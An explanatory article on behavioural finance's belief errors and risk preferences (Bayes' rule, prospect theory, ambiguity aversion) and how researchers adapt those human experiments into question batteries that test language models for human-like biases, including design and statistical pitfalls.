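# Testing AI decision makers with behavioural finance's catalogue of belief errors and risk preferences

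## What behavioural finance means by belief errors and risk preferences

Behavioural finance is the branch of economics that uses psychology to explain how people invest and how market prices form. It developed in the 1980s and 1990s around a list of ways real investors differ from the rational investor in textbooks. Many of these come from short laboratory questions about gambles, urns of coloured balls and the occupations of strangers. Since about 2023, researchers have put similar questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether a machine that gives financial advice or handles money makes the same mistakes as people. What these tests can show depends a good deal on what the field's categories originally meant.

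### The textbook investor

*Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume* (Barberis, 2018) describes the textbook investor as someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule as soon as news arrives, and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Bayes' rule fixes how far evidence should move an opinion. For two rival explanations A and B of some data D, it reads:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

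The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the data. The last ratio on the right is the base rate, the odds before seeing the data, and the middle ratio measures how much better A accounts for the data than B does. Suppose that one fund manager in ten has real skill and beats the market in 70% of years, while the other nine beat it in half of them. A manager beats the market three years running. Skilled managers do that with probability 0.343 and ordinary ones with probability 0.125, so the record favours skill by about 2.7 to 1. But the odds of skill started at 1 to 9, so the chance that this manager has skill is still only 23%. An investor who feels sure that the manager has skill is mistaken, and the gap between the investor's confidence and 23% measures the error.

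Expected utility is the rule for choosing. The investor scores each option by

$$\sum_i p_i\,U(W+x_i)$$

where W is present wealth, x with the subscript i is the gain or loss in outcome i, p is that outcome's probability, and U is the satisfaction of ending up with a given amount. U rises with wealth but flattens out, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a student, and this flattening makes the investor averse to risk. How averse is a matter of taste.

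Behavioural finance sorts departures by the rule they break. A belief error is a systematic gap between someone's probability judgements or forecasts and what the evidence supports. A non-standard risk preference shows up even in a person who has every probability right, in the way that person ranks the gambles. (Whether the ranking then counts as an error is a dispute of its own.)

### The list of belief errors

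*A Survey of Behavioral Finance* (2003), by Barberis and the economist Richard Thaler, is a standard statement of the catalogue. Under beliefs, it lists overconfidence, optimism and wishful thinking, representativeness, conservatism, belief perseverance, anchoring, and availability. Under preferences, it lists only prospect theory and ambiguity aversion.

Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type. In an example Barberis takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a man named Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, and people must judge whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a lawyer. Many people lean towards librarian, although lawyers far outnumber librarians. They judge by how well the description fits and ignore the base rate, as the investor with the star fund manager did.

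The same heading covers neglect of sample size. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people believe in a "law of small numbers", meaning that they expect even a short run of data to resemble the process that produced it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will expect tails after five heads, which is the gambler's fallacy. Someone who doesn't know a share's true average return will infer a high average from a few good months and expect more of the same. The same mistaken belief can therefore lead people to bet on reversal or continuation, depending on whether they know the process.

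Conservatism is revising beliefs too little in response to new evidence. *Behavioral Finance at 40* (Barberis, 2025), a lecture on the state of the field, describes a kind of experiment that psychologists began running in the 1960s. Urn A holds 700 blue chips and 300 green ones, and urn B holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight blue and four green. People commonly put the chance that the urn was A at 0.7 to 0.8, but the right answer is 0.97. Similarly, in markets, a company's share price tends to keep rising for weeks after it announces surprisingly good earnings, as if investors had taken in only part of the news on the day.

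So the catalogue includes both giving the starting odds too little weight and giving them too much, and a critic may fairly ask when to expect each error. One partial answer is a 1998 model by Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in which investors underreact to an isolated piece of earnings news and overreact to a string of similar news. Barberis still considers reconciling the two errors an open problem.

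Overconfidence includes several errors. The most important for testing is overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. When researchers ask people for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true figure, the range contains it only about half the time. Overplacement means rating oneself too high relative to others, as when far more than half of a group claim to be above the median. Mark Grinblatt and Matti Keloharju linked overconfidence to trading. They compared the confidence that Finnish conscripts reported at 19 or 20 with the level their aptitude scores warranted, and found that a larger excess predicted more frequent share trading years later. Optimism means having too favourable a view of one's own prospects, and is common among people who start companies.

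Availability is judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. Newspapers write about the new listings that became Microsoft or Google and ignore the mediocre ones, so buyers of newly listed shares overestimate their chance of a spectacular return. Anchoring is starting from an initial figure and adjusting too little from it, as when an investor thinks a share is cheap merely because it once cost twice as much. Belief perseverance is holding on to an opinion after the evidence has turned against it. For example, a shareholder who decided long ago that a company is well run will blame each profit warning on bad luck.

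### What later surveys moved to the centre

Fifteen years after the survey with Thaler, Barberis gave pride of place to a belief error that had no heading of its own in 2003. Extrapolation is expecting recent movements to continue more strongly than the data warrant. In his model the investor's forecast of the next price change is a weighted average of past ones. Leaving out a term for the starting point, it is

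$$E_t[P_{t+1}-P_t]=(1-\theta)\sum_{k\ge 1}\theta^{\,k-1}\,(P_{t-k}-P_{t-k-1})$$

where P is the price and θ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old price changes fade from the forecast. Estimates from surveys of investors put θ near 0.9 in quarterly data, so that roughly the past two years dominate. In those surveys the average forecast goes up after the stock market has risen, and the returns that follow tend to be lower. This second finding is what turns a habit into an error. Expecting a trend to continue is not foolish in itself, since shares that have done well over six months or a year do tend to keep doing well for a while, and traders profit from it. In Barberis's model the profitable trader buys at once, while the extrapolator arrives a period later and pushes the price past what the asset is worth. Representativeness is one candidate for the cause, so the headings overlap.

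*Behavioral Finance* (Hirshleifer, 2014) instead groups the material by psychological cause: mental shortcuts, feelings that cut analysis short, and self-deception. It has a long section on limited attention, which means failing to use relevant information that is available or making too much of information that stands out. Its opening case is EntreMed, whose share price rose about 600% over a weekend when news of a cancer drug appeared in print again, five months after it was first published. Investors also pay less attention on Fridays, so they react less to earnings announced then, and the price drifts correspondingly more afterwards.

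Barberis also includes inattention, as a form of bounded rationality, the idea that people do the best they can with limited mental capacity. He objects that limited capacity cannot fully explain investors' behaviour. Many pay for actively managed funds that do worse after fees than an index fund, which holds the whole market, even though buying the index fund would take less thought.

The more important difference is where each scheme draws the line between belief errors and preferences. Hirshleifer places loss aversion and probability weighting, both parts of prospect theory, in his section on attention and cognitive processing. He accepts that economists can conveniently model loss aversion as a preference, but argues that it can also be seen as a mistake of analysis or belief, because people sort a continuous range of outcomes into "gain" and "loss" and then treat a tiny loss as different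 in kind from a tiny gain. *An inclusive taxonomy of behavioral biases* (2017) uses three groups: heuristics and biases; choices, values and frames; and social factors. It puts herding under social factors, though herding can also involve a mistaken belief. An investor who sees ten people buy a share may count ten independent opinions when most of the ten were copying each other.

### Prospect theory

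Among the alternatives to expected utility, economists have applied prospect theory most widely in finance. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, built it from choices that expected utility could not accommodate, such as the extra pull of outcomes that are certain over outcomes that are merely probable. Their revised version, which finance now mostly uses, came in Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. A person gives a gamble the value

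$$V=\sum_i \pi_i\,v(x_i)$$

Each x is now a gain or loss from a reference point, such as the price paid for a share, and total wealth has dropped out. The value function v is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

and the decision weights π come from a probability weighting function, which for gains is

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

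The formula for losses is the same, with δ in place of γ. If a gamble has only one non-zero outcome, with probability p, that outcome's weight is w(p). If there are several gains, the weight of each is w of the probability of doing at least that well minus w of the probability of doing better. The weight of each loss is calculated the same way, from the probabilities of doing at least that badly and of doing worse. This method overweights extreme outcomes.

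| Parameter | What it controls | Value with no distortion | Median estimate, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, β | How fast extra gains (α) or losses (β) lose their force | 1 | 0.88 for both |
| λ | How much more a loss weighs than an equal gain | 1 | 2.25 |
| γ | Distortion of probabilities of gains | 1 | 0.61 |
| δ | Distortion of probabilities of losses | 1 | 0.69 |

The loss aversion coefficient λ is the best known of these. Most people refuse an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100. That refusal is very hard to explain under expected utility, because someone with ordinary attitudes to large risks should be nearly indifferent to risk at such small stakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked how large a gain would make an even bet acceptable, and the median answers were 61 dollars against a loss of 25, 101 against 50 and 202 against 100. Loss aversion is a leading explanation of why investors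 have historically demanded much higher returns on shares than on safe bonds.

Exponents below 1 give diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. People usually prefer a sure gain of 500 dollars to an even chance of winning 1,000, but prefer an even chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 500. An investor may hold on to a losing share for the same reason, gambling that its price will return to what they paid.

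With γ at 0.61, the formula gives a 5% chance of a gain a weight of about 0.13 and a 90% chance a weight of about 0.71. Giving small chances too much weight makes lottery tickets appealing and, for losses, insurance. Investors eagerly buy shares with a small chance of an enormous payoff for the same reason, and those shares earn poor returns on average. Barberis is explicit that a person offered a 0.001 chance of 5,000 dollars knows exactly what 0.001 means and still gives the prize more weight than that, so these weights are not mistaken beliefs.

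The median estimates come from an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman paid 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford a flat fee to choose between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The median student valued a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars and a 95% chance at 78, and 22 of the 25 showed the full fourfold pattern of seeking risk for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoiding it for likely gains and unlikely losses. Individual answers were noisy, though. When the same gamble came up again in another session, the two sets of valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average. Later studies put the exponent nearer 0.7, so the exact values are less reliable than the general shape.

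Two limits of the theory matter when writing questions based on it. People overweight small chances when a gamble is described to them in words and numbers, but not when they learn the odds by sampling outcomes themselves. The theory also does not specify which gains and losses a person considers. Suppose someone weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and already faces an even chance of gaining 30,000 dollars or losing 10,000. Barberis shows that this person should accept the bet of 110 against 100 if they merge the two risks, because the bet slightly improves the total. Refusing it requires narrow framing as well as loss aversion. Narrow framing is the habit of judging each new risk on its own.

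### Ambiguity aversion

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of bets with unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 test uses one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No belief about the unknown urn justifies both choices, because its 100 balls cannot include fewer than 50 red and fewer than 50 black. In one formal account, the person considers every possible mix and judges each bet by its worst case.

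In finance, ambiguity aversion could explain why many households own no shares and why investors favour companies in their own country. Barberis finds the direct evidence limited, and familiarity could also explain the preference for domestic companies. A Brazilian investor who disliked ambiguity should favour American shares, which have a long, well-documented history of returns, but the available evidence suggests that Brazilian investors favour Brazilian shares.

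### What the categories were chosen to explain

Economists built this list from ideas that explained something about markets, not from a survey of the mind. In 2018, Barberis considered three frameworks central to the field: extrapolation, which explains booms, crashes and swings in prices; overconfidence, which explains the volume of trading; and utility from gains and losses, which explains average returns. Overconfidence raises trading volume because it makes investors more willing to act on their own estimates. When a share they value at 20 dollars is selling for 15, a rational investor suspects that other people know something and holds back, while an overconfident one trusts the private estimate and buys. Only overconfident investors produce anything like the trading volume of the American market, where more than the entire stock of shares changes hands in a year.

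Barberis argues in his lecture that only biases that affect many investors in a correlated way have a chance of moving prices, because errors in random directions cancel out. This filter also excludes traits that have little to do with risk. Hyperbolic discounting, an excessive pull towards immediate rewards, is widely used elsewhere in economics but rarely in the study of asset prices. Individual investors' mistakes, such as trading too much and diversifying too little, provide a second body of evidence, but there too researchers focus on what costs people money. A trait's place on the list is therefore evidence that it helps to explain how human investors behave in the aggregate, but much weaker evidence that it is a basic unit of anyone's thinking.

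Critics inside finance have complained for decades that the list is too loose. Eugene Fama predicted in 1998 that the field would end up with a new psychological assumption for every fact. Shefrin (2009), a founder of the field and a friendlier critic, also saw "an ad hoc collection of models that lack mutual consistency and a unifying structure" in *Behavioralizing Finance*. Barberis replies to Fama that researchers have kept to a handful of ideas. This answers the complaint about the number of assumptions but not Shefrin's complaint about consistency, and Barberis concedes that no unified model of belief and preference yet exists.

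The latest attempt to supply one goes below the categories. Barberis calls it the "cognitive turn": over roughly the past five years economists have looked for the roots of beliefs and preferences in attention, memory, learning and mental noise. His main example is the work of Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber on cognitive uncertainty, a person's own doubt about what the right answer is. Someone in doubt mixes a rough calculation with a default, so that on average

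$$\text{answer}=k\times\text{correct answer}+(1-k)\times\text{default}$$

where k falls as the calculation gets noisier. In the urn problem the default is 0.5 and the correct answer 0.97, so a typical reply of 0.75 implies a k of a little over one half. The same pull towards a middling default makes people price a long shot too high and a near-certainty too low, which is probability weighting. Enke and Graeber found conservatism mainly among participants who reported real doubt, and much stronger probability weighting when doubt was high.

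If they are right, one belief error and one risk preference in the catalogue have the same cause. Barberis concludes from this that buying lottery-like shares is more of a mistake than economists had thought, because it reflects the brain's limits rather than a true taste for long odds. He is cautious about the programme as a whole, because so far it has mostly reinterpreted known findings, and because too many low-level concepts could bring back the indiscipline that Fama warned of.

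### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it to predict enormous amounts of existing text, then train it further to follow instructions. To answer a question, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Because the draw is partly random, the question about Steve can produce "librarian" on one run and "lawyer" on the next. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, though tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change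 the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. A tester therefore has to ask the same question many times to see the distribution of answers.

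## Choosing categories and turning human experiments into test questions

Anyone who builds a test battery (a set of questions, each aimed at one category, with a fixed scoring rule) first has to decide what it is for. A bank that wants a chatbot to advise customers and an economist who wants artificial investors for a simulated market might ask the same model the same question about a gamble and hope for opposite answers.

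### What the test is for

One purpose is screening a system before it makes decisions or advises on them. Language models already filter trading signals and search company filings for clues about returns, according to *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026). A model does well in screening if it gives the rational answer and keeps giving it when an irrelevant detail changes. The categories tested should match the system's job. *Fin-Bias* (2026), for example, tests whether models correct the human bias in long financial texts. A trading system that reads overconfident company reports could pass on that overconfidence even if it has none of its own.

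The human catalogue is only a starting point for screening. A company's name can distort a model's judgement of whether a financial text is good or bad news, an error that behavioural finance did not set out to catch. *CogBias* (2026), a general battery with 11 categories in four families, has one family for errors that come from how developers train language models. Models can also err in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from 2025 or later and found that changes of framing reliably moved their answers in the opposite direction to people's. An auditor who tested only for the human framing effect would have passed these models.

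A second purpose is to simulate human investors, in which case the model should make the mistakes people make. Builders of artificial markets have long written loss aversion into their simulated traders by hand. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) presents language models as a possible replacement for these hand-written rules, on the grounds that a model trained on human writing may have picked up human biases, including how they vary with context. A good response therefore departs from the rational benchmark in the way most human participants did.

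Matching the most common human answer is not enough. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks that a simulation also reproduce how widely people's answers vary and how their answers to different questions correlate. Imitating particular investors is even harder. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) compared models' predictions with the trading records of the individuals they were meant to represent. When predicting whether an investor would trade at all, no model reliably beat a simple rule that assumes recent activity will continue.

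The third purpose is to study how models work. The researcher wants a tendency that can be traced to something inside the model and changed on purpose, so neither a rational nor a human-like answer is good in itself. For example, *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) measured a model's preference among investments, then tested whether intervening at one place inside the network could move that preference to a chosen level. Lin demands the most evidence for claims about mechanism, because a model can reach the same answer as a person through a completely different process.

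### Sixteen questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) wrote *Behavioral Economics of AI* with the first two purposes in mind: to find out whether economists can use language models as stand-ins for people, and whether AI agents are reliable in jobs that people used to do. They asked twelve models sixteen questions, six on preferences and ten on beliefs. They chose the questions partly to cover Barberis's three central ideas, which are prospect theory, extrapolation and overconfidence. Seven of the sixteen come from Kahneman and Tversky's papers.

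| Category | What the model has to answer | Source experiment or example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | A sure 500 dollars or an even chance of 1,000, first as a gain, then as a loss | Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | Risk preference |
| Loss aversion | Accept an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100? | Barberis and Thaler, 2003 | Risk preference |
| Probability weighting | A sure 5 dollars or a 0.001 chance of 5,000, as a gain, then as a loss | Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | Risk preference |
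| Narrow framing | Drive to another shop to save 5 dollars on a 15-dollar calculator? On a 125-dollar one? | Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | Risk preference |
| Ambiguity aversion | Bet on an urn with a known mix of colours or an unknown one | Ellsberg, 1961 | Risk preference |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow; then the same choice 30 days later | Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002 | Time preference |
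| Sample size neglect | Does a large or a small hospital have more days with over 60% boys? | Tversky and Kahneman, 1974 | Belief |
| Sample size neglect | Which of two post offices more often registers men who average six feet? | Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, 1990 | Belief |
| Sample size neglect | Do 9 draws from a small urn or 15 from a large one better reveal the majority colour? | Bar-Hillel, 1979 | Belief |
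| Base rate neglect | Is Jack an engineer, if 70 of 100 people are? If 30 are? | Kahneman and Tversky, 1973 | Belief |
| Conjunction fallacy | Is Linda more likely a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist? | Tversky and Kahneman, 1983 | Belief |
| Gambler's fallacy | The chance of tails after a coin has landed heads | Rabin, 2002 | Belief |
| Confirmation bias | Which of four cards to turn over to test a rule | Wason and Johnson-Laird, 1972 | Belief |
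| Anchoring | The share of African countries in the UN, after a wheel of fortune shows 10, then 65 | Tversky and Kahneman, 1974 | Belief |
| Overprecision | Ranges with 90% confidence for 20 facts | Deaves, Lüders and Luo, 2009 | Belief |
| Overestimation | Ten questions about investing, then a guess at one's own score | Moore and Healy, 2008 | Belief |

The types come from Bini and colleagues, who oddly put the calculator question under risk preferences even though nothing in it is uncertain.

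The sixteen questions test extrapolation only indirectly. None of them shows a run of prices and requires a prediction of what comes next. The three questions on sample size and the one on base rates stand in for this, on the theory that representativeness makes people extrapolate. Bini and colleagues did add a separate forecasting task for the models that accept images. Because three of the ten belief questions test sample size, any count of "belief questions answered rationally" also gives that error three times the weight of anchoring.

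The battery omits several of the surveys' headings. It has no belief questions on optimism, conservatism, belief perseverance or availability, and its overconfidence questions don't cover overplacement. The lack of a conservatism question matters most, because a battery that tests for base rate neglect but not its opposite can't detect a model that revises its opinions too slowly. The battery also omits herding and limited attention, the latter of which is hard to test with a five-line question that contains every relevant fact and little else. The preference questions cover both survey headings, prospect theory and ambiguity aversion, and add hyperbolic discounting.

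### From experiment to prompt

Bini and colleagues sent the questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions to a model and collect the replies. Each prompt gives general instructions, then a template for the answer, then the question in words close to the original.

For most questions, the template requires a choice or an estimate, a confidence level between 0 and 1, an explanation in under 50 words, and a letter that classes the reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The fixed format lets a program sort thousands of replies without anyone reading them. But it also makes a model give its answer before its explanation, which could be a handicap on questions that need calculation.

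Keeping the original wording allows a comparison with the answers people gave decades ago. Bini and colleagues made one exception in the calculator question, where they cut the drive from 20 minutes to 5 because five dollars buys less than it did in 1981. Lin instead advises paraphrasing a question while keeping its role in the theory, because the famous version may be in a model's training text. Some questions also assume that the respondent has lived a human life. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) adapted a 33-statement questionnaire about socially desirable behaviour and had to drop 17 statements about emotions, thoughts and real-world encounters.

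Seven of the sixteen questions consist of two scenarios, and the bias shows only in the pair. The question on diminishing sensitivity works like this:

1. In scenario A the respondent has just received 1,000 dollars and chooses between an even chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure gain of 500.
2. In scenario B the respondent has received 2,000 dollars and chooses between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500.
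3. Both sure options leave the respondent 1,500 dollars richer. Both gambles leave an even chance of being 1,000 or 2,000 dollars richer.

Someone who cares only about final wealth must therefore make the same choice in A and B, but most people take the sure gain in A and gamble in B.

To get both answers from one respondent, Bini and colleagues put both scenarios in a single API call and treat each call as a participant. They instruct the model to treat the scenarios as completely separate, but this can't fully isolate the second answer, because the model produces it from text that includes the first scenario and the first answer. A prompt that shows the wheel of fortune stopping at 10 and then at 65 gives the model a strong hint that the number is irrelevant.

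They repeated each question 100 times per model at a temperature of 0.5. The twelve models came out between 2022 and 2024 and belong to four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Each family includes a large model, a smaller one of about the same generation and an older one. For Claude, these are Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2. The OpenAI models fit this scheme less well. The paper treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4 but gives no parameter count for it, and GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test (88.7 against 86.5).

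Finally, Bini and colleagues sort every reply into one of three groups. In the example above, taking the sure option twice counts as rational, and taking the sure gain but gambling on the loss counts as human-like. The remaining two patterns count as "other". Gambling both times falls into this group, even though it is as consistent as playing safe both times, because the scoring rule assumes an investor who dislikes risk. The size of the "other" group also depends on the question format. A model that answered at random would land there half the time on this question, but never on the bet of 110 against 100, where the only answers are accepting, which counts as rational, and refusing, which counts as human-like.

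### Control and treatment versions

Malberg and colleagues built their battery for managers. They ranked the 188 cognitive biases on an existing chart by how many management publications mention each one, then kept the top 30, after replacing five that they could not test or that duplicated others. Bini and colleagues chose their categories by importance for share prices, which evidently produces a different list. Malberg and colleagues include conservatism, availability, optimism and the disposition effect (selling winning shares too early and holding losing ones too long), all of which Bini and colleagues leave out, but have no heading for overconfidence, ambiguity aversion or base rate neglect.

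Each test has a control version and a treatment version of the same decision. In one test of anchoring, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide how much of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media, in steps from 0% to 100%. The treatment version is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The model answers the two versions in separate calls, so it can't compare them, and it may reason freely before a second prompt extracts its choice. Temperature is zero, and a random half of the tests list the options in reverse order, because models sometimes choose an option because of its position.

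In the most common form of the score, a₁ is the control answer, a₂ the treatment answer, and k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction:

$$m=\frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)}$$

A score of zero means the treatment made no difference. The main advantage of this measure over sorting answers into rational and human-like is that nobody has to say what share of a budget the manager ought to spend. The limitation is that a model that recommended spending 100% every time would get a perfect score.

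The formula gives a move from 3 to 6 on the scale the same score, 0.5, as a move from 1 to 2. Kraishan, who reused 30 of these tests, averaged ten runs of each version and divided the shift by the length of the scale, so on an 11-point scale the two moves score 0.3 and 0.1. Dropping the sign of the score causes a different problem, because it counts noise as bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picks options at random. Its average score was close to zero, as it should be, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any language model they tested.

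Not every bias is a response to one irrelevant detail. In the test of loss aversion, both versions offer a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with an even chance of losing the same amount or winning more than twice as much. Only the order of the options changes. The gamble is better on average only if the win is more than three times the sure gain. If the win is less than that, a model that maximised its expected winnings would take the sure gain and be scored as loss averse.

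Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 scenarios to fill the templates, covering eight management jobs in each of 25 industries. With five variants of each scenario for each of the 30 biases, the battery has 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and found three with flaws that could matter. They ran the battery on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models.

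### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred people

A hundred calls to one model all use the same network with the same parameters and differ only in the random draw of tokens, whereas a hundred people have different histories that shape their answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges that repeated calls may be independent draws from that model's distribution of answers. But counting them as independent participants inflates the sample and makes the results look more precise than they are, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

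The repeated runs do answer a narrow question well: how often does this version of this model give this answer to this exact text? With 100 runs, the standard error of that proportion is at most five percentage points. For any wider claim they add little. If n is the total number of answers, r the number of runs per question, and ρ the share of the variation in answers that lies between questions rather than between runs, the number of independent answers they are worth is roughly

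$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.9, 600 answers to six preference questions provide less information than seven independent answers. A value that high is plausible because the runs in the Bini study hardly differed. For the four large models, every reply fell into the same group in 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question.

Testing several wordings of a question shows whether a result survives changes that shouldn't matter. Lin cites moral judgements that shifted when researchers relabelled "Case 1" as "(A)". Testing several scenarios shows whether a tendency extends beyond a single story, such as one about buying a jacket and a calculator. Kraishan made 12,350 calls but had only five scenarios per bias, and so used the scenario as the unit of analysis. On loss aversion, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction to humans, with an average score of −0.59 on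 a scale from −1 to 1. But results varied so much between scenarios that the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 0.03. Treating each call as a participant would have hidden that variation. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million responses, but from only 220 handwritten scenarios.

A study can support a claim about language models in general only if it samples different models. Even different models are not fully independent, because developers train new ones partly on text that older ones wrote (*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, 2024). With fewer than about five models, Lin would treat any comparison as describing only those models.

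Researchers who want to simulate people can instead give each call its own persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) does this, matching the number and mix of personas to the participants in the original experiment. This can add some of the variety that repeated calls lack, but all the answers still come from one model.

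Bini and colleagues partly allow for this by clustering standard errors by question when they compare groups of models, instead of treating all 19,150 replies as independent. But that leaves six clusters for preferences and ten for beliefs, and Lin warns that the usual method tends to overstate certainty when there are fewer than roughly 20.

### The overall finding

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the questions about preferences. Their answers to the questions about beliefs were less human-like and more often rational.

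The result on preferences is the less secure of the two. When Bini and colleagues compared large models with small ones of about the same generation, the large ones gave clearly fewer rational answers, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The trend has not continued uniformly either. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of human participants and with a rule that maximises the expected payoff. Models trained to reason at length tended to choose rationally, and framing a gamble as a gain or a loss did not affect their choices. Ordinary conversational models were less rational and slightly more human-like.

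## Deciding what counts as a rational answer

Whoever designs a test battery has to choose the standard for a rational answer. Bini and colleagues use the textbook investor, whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule and whose choices maximise expected utility. Bayes' rule often leaves a single right answer, but expected utility allows almost any individual choice and rules out only certain combinations of choices.

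### Belief questions

Whoever writes a belief question can usually work out the answer in advance. A fair coin that has just landed heads has an even chance of landing tails next, and Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.

The question about Jack settles less than this. The respondent reads a description of Jack and estimates the chance that he is an engineer, once when 70 of the 100 people in the group are engineers and once when 30 are. Nobody can say exactly how strongly the description points to an engineer, so neither estimate has a correct value. But Bayes' rule does fix how they must relate. The description multiplies the starting odds by the same amount in both versions, so the final odds must differ by a factor of

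$$\frac{7/3}{3/7}=\frac{49}{9}\approx 5.4$$

Someone who says 50% when there are 30 engineers should therefore say about 84% when there are 70.

Forecasts are harder to score. In one task that Bini and colleagues borrowed from experimental economics, the respondent sees 40 past values of a series and predicts the next ones. Each value depends partly on the one before, and a number ρ measures how strongly. The experimenters generated the series, so they know the true ρ and can compare it with the ρ that the forecasts imply. But in the baseline version, the respondent knows only that the process is stable and random. No method could recover ρ exactly from 40 values, so the best estimate those values allow would be a fairer standard than the true ρ. With real share prices, nobody knows the true process.

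### What expected utility leaves open

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare an even chance of winning 10 or losing 1 with an even chance of winning 1,000,010 or losing 1,000,001. Both bets are worth 4.5 on average. The paper's numbers are units of utility, so someone who maximises expected utility must be indifferent between the bets. If the numbers were dollars, anyone who gets less utility from each extra dollar as they get richer would prefer the small bet, and most people would pay a lot to avoid the large one. How much they should pay depends on how quickly the utility of an extra dollar falls, and expected utility theory does not specify a correct rate.

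A preference question can therefore expose an error only through a combination of choices that no utility function fits. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the standard example, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. People first choose between 1 million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Most take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, these choices imply

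$$0.11\,U(1\text{m})>0.10\,U(5\text{m})\quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,U(5\text{m})>0.11\,U(1\text{m})$$

Both can't be true, however much or little the person dislikes risk.

Inconsistency is usually called an error because it can cost money. An investor who prefers share A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original share and less cash. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies this argument, known as the money pump, to AI systems. If a model's preferences are circular in this way, a counterparty can exploit them to take wealth from the person the model acts for, and even a model that reasons well may have such preferences. The argument applies less directly to Allais's problem, where the choices are inconsistent but not circular.

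Some researchers use a stricter standard than expected utility. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, treat choosing the highest expected payoff as a universal law of rational decisions. By that standard, a pensioner who prefers a certain 490 dollars to a 50% chance of 1,000 dollars is making a mistake, whereas expected utility allows the choice as caution. A model could therefore give the same answers on two tests and fail only the one that uses the stricter standard.

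### Problems 11 and 12

The question Bini and colleagues use for diminishing sensitivity comes from Problems 11 and 12 in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Problem 11 offers a certain gain of 500 dollars or a gamble, and Problem 12 a certain loss of 500 or a gamble. The person has first received 1,000 dollars in Problem 11 and 2,000 in Problem 12, so the final amounts match, and both problems ask which side of this comparison is larger:

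$$U(W+1500)\quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac12\,U(W+1000)+\tfrac12\,U(W+2000)$$

A risk-averse person finds the left side larger and takes the certain option in both problems, while a risk seeker gambles in both. For a risk-neutral person, whose utility rises in a straight line, the two sides are equal, so either option is acceptable in each problem. Every possible pair of choices is therefore consistent with expected utility for at least one type of person.

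| Problem 11 | Problem 12 | Who could choose this under expected utility | Label in Bini and colleagues' scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Certain | Risk-averse or risk-neutral | Rational |
| Gamble | Gamble | Risk-seeking or risk-neutral | Other |
| Certain | Gamble | Risk-neutral | Human-like |
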